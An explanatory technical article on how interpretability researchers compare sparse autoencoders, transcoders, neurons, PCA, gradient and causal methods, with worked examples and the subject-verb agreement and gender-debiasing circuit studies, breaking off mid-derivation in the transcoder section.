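# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders compared with causal, gradient and variance-based subspaces as explanations of language model behaviour

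## What a feature basis is and how competing ones are tested

A feature basis is the set of units a researcher uses to describe a neural network's internal state. In a language model, that state consists of long, unlabeled lists of numbers, so explaining the model's behavior requires first deciding which combinations of the numbers to treat as parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, offers several ways to decide. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks out the combinations that vary most. Gradient methods pick out those to which the output is most sensitive, and causal methods pick out those that change behavior in a predicted way when replaced. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of combinations and describe each internal state with a few entries from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,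 2025), a review of the field, calls SAEs and their relatives the most popular of the methods that need no labels and discusses their defects over several pages.

Sharkey and colleagues divide explaining a network into breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They contrast this with a second approach, which starts from a concept (a property that a person can name, such as "the subject is plural") and looks for where the network represents it. SAEs and PCA take the first approach, while most causal methods take the second, which requires the researcher to know beforehand what to look for.

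### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and it has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many experiments. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The model then converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.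 The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Researchers use "activation" for the whole vector at one layer and token position, whether of the residual stream or of neurons.

Neurons are the obvious first candidate for a unit. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions and gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating its vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them leaves the model's outputs unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

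In practice even neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. On this account, an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present.

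Elhage and colleagues produced superposition on purpose in very small networks. Each input was a list x of numbers, one per concept, which the network had to squeeze into a shorter list h and then recover:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When the concepts were always present and differed in importance, a network with two dimensions and five concepts kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, the network stored all of them as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. These directions interfere with each other. Neighbors are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is fully present, the next appears to be present at cos 72°, or about 0.31, of full strength. The bias b and the ReLU can filter out small false signals like this, and rare concepts are seldom present together. Without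 the ReLU, the network is purely linear and gains nothing by storing more concepts than it has dimensions, so it ends up with the same solution as PCA.

How far this applies to real language models is less certain, as Elhage and colleagues warned. Bricken and colleagues later showed that a neuron can mix concepts without superposition. For example, a model might have one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model can't distinguish the other three, and its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron predicts better, so training favors it. Superposition remains a working hypothesis. It would also make stored concepts interfere with one another, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner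 and Conerly, 2025) treats as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole model.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model stores many rare concepts along overlapping directions, a method that recovers them must allow more directions than dimensions and must assume that few are active at once. An SAE does both. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

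f(x) = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df(x) + b

Here E and D are matrices, a and b are vectors of constants, and σ is an activation function that sets most of the values to zero. Each column dᵢ of D is a direction in the space of activations, and the columns together form the dictionary. A feature, in this setting, is one entry of the dictionary, and it may or may not match a concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimize the average of

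‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on the feature values, weighted by λ. Each feature value is multiplied by the length of its direction dᵢ because otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature value and doubling every direction. A transcoder has nearly the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

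Training an SAE requires many activations but no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently pursued the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Templeton and colleagues then trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

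Other algorithms solve the same mathematical problem more exactly. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they require more computation, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is less likely to do this because it is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

With ReLU as σ and an L1 penalty, an SAE systematically underestimates the strength of the features it finds. If a feature is present at strength 3 along a direction of length 1, and the SAE estimates its strength as f, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 2.5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and training on reconstruction error alone. It used TopK as σ, which keeps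 the k largest values and sets the others to zero. TopK also fixes the number of active features directly, whereas an L1 penalty has to be tuned to reach the desired number.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead used JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ, sets values below θ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active features (the average count is called L0) and ignores their size. In the example above, the SAE now either keeps the feature at exactly 3, which adds λ to the loss, or drops it, which adds an error of 9. The count does not change when a threshold moves by a tiny amount, so ordinary training gets no signal for adjusting θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate a gradient from the values in a narrow window around the threshold.

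To compare the functions, suppose the encoder produces the values 3.0, 0.6, 0.4 and −1.0 for a token before σ is applied, and only the 3.0 reflects something really present. ReLU keeps three features, two of them false. Lowering the constants in a by 0.6 removes the false ones but also reduces the true one to 2.4. TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 both return only the 3.0, unchanged. Now suppose the next token produces 3.0, 2.5, 0.2 and −1.0, and the first two values reflect features really present. JumpReLU keeps both, but TopK discards the 2.5 because it allows only one feature per token.

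*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened the TopK rule to fix only the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, and reported better reconstructions than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A more practical difference is that TopK makes each feature's value depend on all the others. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an SAE with TopK and then swapped in JumpReLU, so that chosen features could be computed one at a time. The choice of activation function seems to matter less for readability. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and language models judge random features from SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU, TopK and an older gated design did about equally well.

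A dictionary of this kind lets a researcher find things nobody thought to look for. But the researcher still has to choose the text that supplies the activations, and the features depend on that choice. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained only on ordinary pretraining text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them.

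### Rival units and the interventions that test them

Like an SAE, PCA uses unlabeled activations. It computes their covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together, and finds the matrix's eigenvectors. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA takes little compute and gives a unique set of directions unless two variances are equal. But it cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a main reason the field has moved away from it.

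The output gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most quickly raise a chosen number that the model computes, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Computing it takes one input and one backward pass through the model, a procedure also used in training, and requires no dataset or labels. The gradient applies only to that input and that output, so a researcher who wants a subspace for many inputs has to collect gradients and combine them.

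An interchange intervention runs the model on two inputs. The researcher saves an activation from the source input, then runs the base input and replaces part of its activation with the saved values. If P is the projection onto the chosen directions, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

and everything outside those directions stays as it was. Researchers also call this patching. Suppose the base text begins "The key" and the source text "The keys". If the chosen directions carry the number of the subject, and nothing else that matters, the model should now prefer "are" to "is" while still writing about the same sort of object.

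A causal subspace is a set of directions that passes such tests. Finding one requires pairs of inputs, a named variable, and, for each pair, a prediction of what the model should do after the swap. This is far more supervision than any of the other methods needs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions by training them to pass the tests. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, argues for searching among directions as well as neurons, because interpretable features often lie in subspaces that no set of neurons spans.

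Ablation removes a unit and measures how the output changes. For an SAE feature, this means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation, which sets the feature to zero, or replacing fᵢ with its average value. The argument for using the average is that zeroing a feature can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Either way, the SAE's reconstruction error stays in the activation, so it doesn't contribute to the measured effect. Ablation requires inputs and an output to measure, but no labels.

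Steering adds a direction d, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h, giving h + αd, to change what the model writes. The direction may come from any of these methods or from labeled examples. Steering also requires choosing α and judging the resulting text, and the judging often takes the most work.

### Three small examples

The methods can disagree even when an activation has only two numbers. In the first example, the numbers h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, and the output is 4h₂. The first principal component is the h₁ axis, which holds 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. The base activation is (10, 1), which gives an output of 4, and the source activation is (−10, −1). Patching along the first principal component gives (−10, 1) and leaves the output at 4. Patching along the h₂ axis, which holds the other 1% of the variance, gives (10, −1) and changes the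 output to −4. The output gradient is (0, 4) everywhere, so it points along the h₂ axis, the only one that affects the output.

An SAE can make this mistake too, since its loss also measures squared error, and a dictionary that ignored h₂ would leave only 1% of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an SAE with some reconstruction error may miss exactly what matters for behavior. They point to Braun and colleagues' proposal to train SAEs to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations.

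The second example goes the other way. Three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−½, √3/2)

d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The three features are active equally often, always at strength 1, and for now never together. According to Elhage and colleagues, this triangle is the best way to store three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. The covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't single out any direction. Any two perpendicular axes reconstruct every activation perfectly, but at least one of them will mix the features.

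An SAE with three dictionary entries can recover all three features. Let the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns both be d₁, d₂ and d₃, with no bias terms. When the activation is d₁, the encoder computes 1, −½ and −½, the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns d₁ exactly. (An L1 penalty would shrink the 1 slightly.) This depends on sparsity, because the recovery is exact only when one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the activation is d₁ + d₂, the encoder outputs ½ for each, and the decoder returns a vector half the correct length. If all three are active, they cancel and the activation is zero.

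In the third example, the output is max(0, h₂ − 1), and h₂ is 0 on the current input. The gradient is zero because a small change to h₂ does not affect the output. Patching in h₂ = 3 from another input raises the output by 2. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes, but this interchange intervention makes a large one. The gradient can also overestimate an effect. At h₂ = 3, the output is 2 and the gradient is 1, so estimating the effect of ablation as gradient times change predicts a fall of 3, when the true fall is 2. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the path between the two values, gives the correct answer here. The gradient is 0 for one third of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is ⅔, and ⅔ × 3 = 2. This method requires evaluating the model at several points instead of one, and the researcher still has to choose the path.

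### Four questions about a basis

The claim that one basis is better than another can mean at least four things, and researchers often cite a result on one as support for the others.

One test of a feature basis is how well it reconstructs the activation. The usual measure is variance explained, which can mislead, as the first example shows. A stricter test replaces the original activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. The result still depends heavily on what that damage is compared with. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a scale where zero is the damage from deleting the activation altogether. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure is much more informative, because deleting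 the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a basis explains anything, since a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation would achieve it.

A feature basis can also be tested on whether people can interpret its features. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in their small model. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. This is good evidence that the label is accurate. Weaker tests can give a high score to a poor explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" scores well on an automated test that rewards coverage and hardly penalizes false alarms.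 A feature can also be explained by the tokens it makes more likely. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, report recent findings that such explanations are more promising for controlling what a model writes than explanations based on the text that activates the feature. A feature may therefore have two accurate descriptions, one of the text that activates it and one of its effects, and they may not agree.

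A readable feature may have no effect on the model's behavior. An SAE is trained only on activations, so, as Bricken et al. point out, its features could reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the model's computation. Control tests whether changing a feature changes behavior in the expected way. Bricken et al. fixed the Arabic feature at its highest value in the data while the model continued a list of numbers, and the sampled text fit their interpretation of the feature.

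Successfully controlling the output through a feature does not show that the unmodified model uses that feature. In the third example, suppose that no ordinary text takes h₂ above ½. Steering h₂ to 3 still raises the output by 2, but the model never uses h₂ without intervention. Evidence of use has to come from values that occur without steering, for instance by ablating a feature on ordinary text where it is active. Bricken and colleagues also did this, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. If the output is the larger of h₁ and h₂ and both equal 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, and the output falls only if both are removed.

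## Subject-verb agreement: sparse features against neurons as parts of a circuit

To continue "The girls that the teacher sees" correctly, a language model must rate "have" as more likely than "has", although the nearest noun is singular. It has to carry the information that the subject is plural from "girls" to the end of the clause. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that accounts for one such behavior, drawn as a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges are the influences between them. The units can come from any feature basis, so researchers can compare bases by how many nodes each needs for the same behavior and by whether people can tell what those nodes do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and found that SAE features did much better than neurons. A second team repeated it in January 2026 with a different kind of neuron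 and found that the two did about equally well.

Marks and colleagues adapted their sentences from earlier work by Finlayson and colleagues. Each item is a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In the simplest sentences, the verb comes straight after the subject ("The parents"). In others, a phrase or a relative clause separates the two, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". A fourth set stops inside the relative clause, at "The athlete that the managers", where the verb must agree with "managers".

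They studied Pythia-70M, a very small open research model, and Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia-70M, they trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, with 64 features for each dimension of the activation. For Gemma 2 2B, they used SAEs that Google had released, each with 16,384 features.

### Estimating the effect of every feature

The method needs a number that summarizes the model's choice. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", it is

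m = log P("are") − log P("is")

which should be negative for the singular prompt and positive for the plural one. The indirect effect (IE) of a node a is the change in m when the model runs on one prompt, called clean, while a takes its value from the other, called patch:

IE(a) = m(clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean)

This is an interchange intervention on a single feature. Running it separately for every feature at every layer and token position would take far too long. Attribution patching therefore estimates all the effects together from gradients:

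IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

The estimate takes two forward passes to get the two values of every feature and one backward pass to get the gradients. Suppose a feature for singular nouns has the value 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient of m with respect to it is −0.5. The estimated effect of patching is −0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2, a shift toward "are".

This estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the two values. Marks and colleagues found that it was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients in their experiments, with ten evenly spaced points between the patch value and the clean value. This requires more than ten extra backward passes, and the number grows with the depth of the model, because nodes can share passes only if they don't feed into each other.

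A circuit made only of features would leave out the SAE's reconstruction error and so describe a slightly different model. Marks and colleagues kept the error, ε, as one more node with its own indirect effect. The features and errors add up to exactly the original activation, so the model behaves normally until someone changes one of them. However, an error node has as many dimensions as the activation and has no interpretation.

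The circuit includes every node whose average effect exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude. Because these prompts follow a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

Edges require a further estimate. The weight of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d is the effect of u on m that passes directly from u to d, excluding routes through other nodes between them:

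weight(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

with the nodes in between held constant while computing ∇_u d. In the example, let u be the singular-noun feature, which falls by 4, and let d be a later feature that promotes singular verbs. If d changes by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m changes by −0.8 for each unit of d, the edge has weight −0.8 × 0.5 × (−4) = 1.6. The remaining 0.4 of the effect of u takes other routes. A threshold on the weights then decides which edges to draw.

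### Circuit size and the error nodes

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and measured m again. The faithfulness of the circuit is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. If the whole model scores 5, the fully averaged model 1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.5. A faithful circuit can still miss something, because other parts of the model may be able to do the same job. The completeness test therefore averages the nodes inside the circuit, leaves the rest alone, and computes the same fraction. Here the ideal value is 0. If the rest of the model scores 1.4, completeness is 0.1, and little of the behavior survives without the circuit.

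On held-out sentences, about 100 nodes of the feature circuit accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Accounting for even half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of this test because early layers deal with particular words, and the test sentences contained different ones. In the completeness test, setting a few nodes of the feature circuit to their average values eliminated the model's performance. The same result took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

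These counts favour the features, because a single error node can hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a neuron holds one. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and repeated it without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP layers disrupted the model moderately, but removing those for the residual stream disrupted it severely and limited the faithfulness that any number of features could reach.

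The reconstruction errors of the Pythia SAEs help to explain this. Replacing a single layer's activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream. The same residual-stream SAEs "recovered" 92% to 97% of the loss on a more forgiving scale, which compares reconstructing the activation with deleting it. A circuit without error nodes replaces activations with their reconstructions at layer after layer.

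Even so, the errors don't seem to carry the agreement information by themselves. Performance disappeared when Marks and colleagues replaced the few most important nodes with their average values and left all the errors in place. The model appears to need the features to represent the number of the subject and the errors to keep the rest of its processing intact. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues also reported that better SAEs left less of the total effect in the error nodes, and suggested using that share as a measure of SAE quality.

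To study agreement across a relative clause in detail, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand, which left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that stay active through a whole noun phrase when its main noun is plural, skipping singular nouns inside it. Over 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", so the models handle the two grammatical structures in much the same way. However, both hand-labeled circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they don't account for about four fifths of the behavior.

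Raters also found the features easier to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave random Pythia features an average of 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. For the 30 units with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause, the averages were 62.3 for features and 30.2 for neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may have been more used to this kind of display than most people.

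### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then asked whether readable circuits help people change a model. They trained a simple classifier on each language model's internal activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. The usual remedies for such a shortcut need labeled examples that separate the two signals, such as biographies of male nurses, but the experiment used none.

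Marks and colleagues traced the circuit behind the classifier's answers, using zero in place of the patch value because single biographies have no paired prompt. The circuit contained 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged whether the feature was relevant to profession. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN", for example, and removed one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband". In all, they removed 55 features from Pythia and 43 from Gemma by setting them to zero. They call this procedure SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

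They tested the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means its answers are unrelated to gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
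|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept keywords | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
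| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came very close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features did almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. Choosing the features by human judgment worked about as well as choosing them automatically with the balanced labels.

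The keyword method is the most serious competitor to SHIFT. It needs no SAE. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital", "patient" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. On Gemma it beat the version of SHIFT without retraining by a wide margin. But someone has to list the relevant concepts beforehand, whereas SHIFT lets a person recognize an irrelevant concept when they see it. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to choose the layer for the Gemma experiment. They picked the one where the original classifier generalized worst, which left the most room for improvement.

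Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so instead of having a person choose, they used the balanced labels to select 55 or 43. Even with that advantage, the neurons didn't match SHIFT, because the ones most involved in detecting gender were also useful for detecting profession. But the comparison removes equal numbers of neurons and features, and the circuits above suggest that one of these neurons does much less than one feature.

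### Neurons between the two matrices

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using code from the earlier study. They found each circuit on 300 pairs of prompts and tested it on 40 others. They compared neurons with publicly released SAEs and, like the earlier study, allowed the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes.

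Their neurons were the hidden ones between an MLP layer's two matrices. Marks and colleagues had used the word more loosely, for any single coordinate of an activation, whether or not a nonlinear function was applied to it, so their MLP "neurons" were coordinates of the layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the hidden neurons.

Suppose an MLP layer affects a behaviour through only one hidden neuron, and the layer's second matrix writes that neuron's value h into a four-dimensional output along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). A later layer reads the output along that direction and recovers h. A circuit of hidden neurons needs one node, but a circuit of output coordinates needs four to be completely faithful, because each coordinate supplies only a quarter of what the later layer reads. With thousands of coordinates, the same neuron could require thousands of nodes. An SAE trained on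 the output could learn (½, ½, ½, ½) as a dictionary direction and reduce the circuit to one node again, but it would only have recovered a unit that the layer already had.

In Llama, switching from output coordinates to hidden neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues also found that more of the hidden neurons' effects were very large, so a few neurons could account for more of the total effect. The important neurons were spread fairly evenly through the model, while the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

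With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues. RelP multiplies a gradient by a change in value, as attribution patching does, but computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights, the divisor that normalizes each activation, and part of the nonlinear function in the MLP layers at their values on the current input. Arora and colleagues use this copy only for attribution and test the finished circuit in the original model.

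Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = −1.28 the function is at its lowest point, about −0.28, and its gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that moving x to 0 has no effect, but the function actually rises by 0.28. RelP holds σ(−1.28), about 0.22, constant and predicts a rise of 0.22 × 1.28, which is also about 0.28. RelP is less accurate for a move from −1.28 to 1, where it predicts a rise of 0.50 and the function rises by 1.01. RelP also halves the gradient where the MLP layer multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input, because giving each number credit for the whole product would count it twice.

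With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. These circuits were about as small as circuits of features from SAEs on the MLP outputs, and RelP improved the SAE circuits only slightly. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. RelP's advantage may depend on the size of the units. On a benchmark with circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, the same as plain attribution patching.

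Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a two-step question: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers traced this prompt and, after excluding 12 neurons that were active on every kind of input, had 257 left. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in another model with attribution graphs built from transcoders.

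The researchers then multiplied each group's values by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected from the group's label. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, but not for the "state" group. The researchers also scaled one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions, and in most of them this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some single neurons have a consistent role, although the 23 neurons were chosen partly because they were readable.

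### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of a neuron. The model can't be the main reason, because both teams tested Gemma 2 2B. On that model, Arora and colleagues again found that hidden neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did, and that they came close to SAE features. Marks and colleagues had needed 50,000 neurons where 500 features were enough, also a ratio of about 100. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because Marks and colleagues' neurons included coordinates of the attention outputs and the residual stream, and the two teams compared circuits at different levels of faithfulness. Still, they suggest that changing the definition can remove nearly all of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

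The attribution method accounts for a smaller part. Both teams rank nodes by estimated effect and keep the top ones, so the size of a circuit depends on the ranking as well as the basis. A poor estimate makes a circuit look larger than it has to be. If three neurons are enough for a behavior but one of them is ranked fiftieth, the circuit will have 50 nodes.

Pythia-70M's older design may still matter. Llama and Gemma 2 have gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of numbers together, while Pythia's MLP layers have no gates. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have allowed models to store more features while keeping neurons sparse. If so, hidden neurons might do less well in Pythia than in the newer models.

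The agreement task no longer supports the claim that small circuits require a learned dictionary. An SAE takes a lot of computation to train and leaves errors that no one can interpret, while hidden neurons come with the model and reproduce each MLP layer exactly. Anyone who claims that a dictionary gives smaller circuits now has to compare it with these neurons.

The argument that SAE features are more readable than neurons has been weakened less. The earlier study's poor ratings for neurons relied on a looser definition of a neuron, so they are weak evidence about hidden neurons, and the same is true of the classifier experiment. But the evidence that hidden neurons are readable consists mostly of examples and automatic descriptions, which can miss what a neuron does. In a further test on addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed to the answer almost only when the sum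 ended in 7, but its automatic description was about years in texts on US presidents and historical timelines. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they pruned connections as well, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness on the agreement task.

Hidden neurons also exist only in the MLP layers, so describing what passes through the attention outputs or the residual stream still requires another way of choosing directions. When Arora and colleagues test a circuit of neurons, the attention layers keep running and carry the information that "girls" is plural past "the teacher sees" to the position of the verb.

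## Transcoders: explaining an MLP layer by the features it computes

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer shows what the layer writes into the residual stream, but not how the layer computes it, because the SAE reconstructs the output from the output itself. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so it describes the step between them. Each transcoder feature detects a pattern in the input and adds a vector to the output in response.

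Researchers can also use SAEs to test for causal effects across an MLP layer. They train one SAE on each side of the layer, then change, or patch, a feature before it and measure a feature after it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching on one input doesn't show how the features interact on others. For example, patching on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames makes a later feature fire, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same in another sentence, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without that effect.

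The difficulty is the nonlinear function inside the layer. If a hidden neuron computes ReLU(u − 1), where u is the value of an SAE feature before the layer, its gradient with respect to u is 0 when u < 1 and 1 when u > 1. Averaging the gradient over many inputs gives a value that is wrong in both cases. A real SAE feature usually involves many hidden neurons, each with its own threshold.

### The fixed and variable parts of a connection

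For an MLP layer with input x, the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues computes

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

TC(x) = Dz + b

and training minimizes the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here z holds the feature values, and the second term is the usual L1 penalty. For the hidden neuron above, a transcoder can learn the feature z = ReLU(u − 1). This feature includes the threshold, and everything between one feature and the next is linear.

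This makes it possible to split the connection between two features into a part that never changes and a part that depends on the input. The residual stream that a later MLP layer reads is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. If transcoders replace the MLP layers, an earlier layer's output is in turn a sum of zᵢdᵢ over its features, plus a constant, where dᵢ is the i-th column of D. A feature j in the later layer takes the dot product of this whole sum with its own encoder direction eⱼ, a row of that layer's E. The share that comes directly from feature i is

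zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

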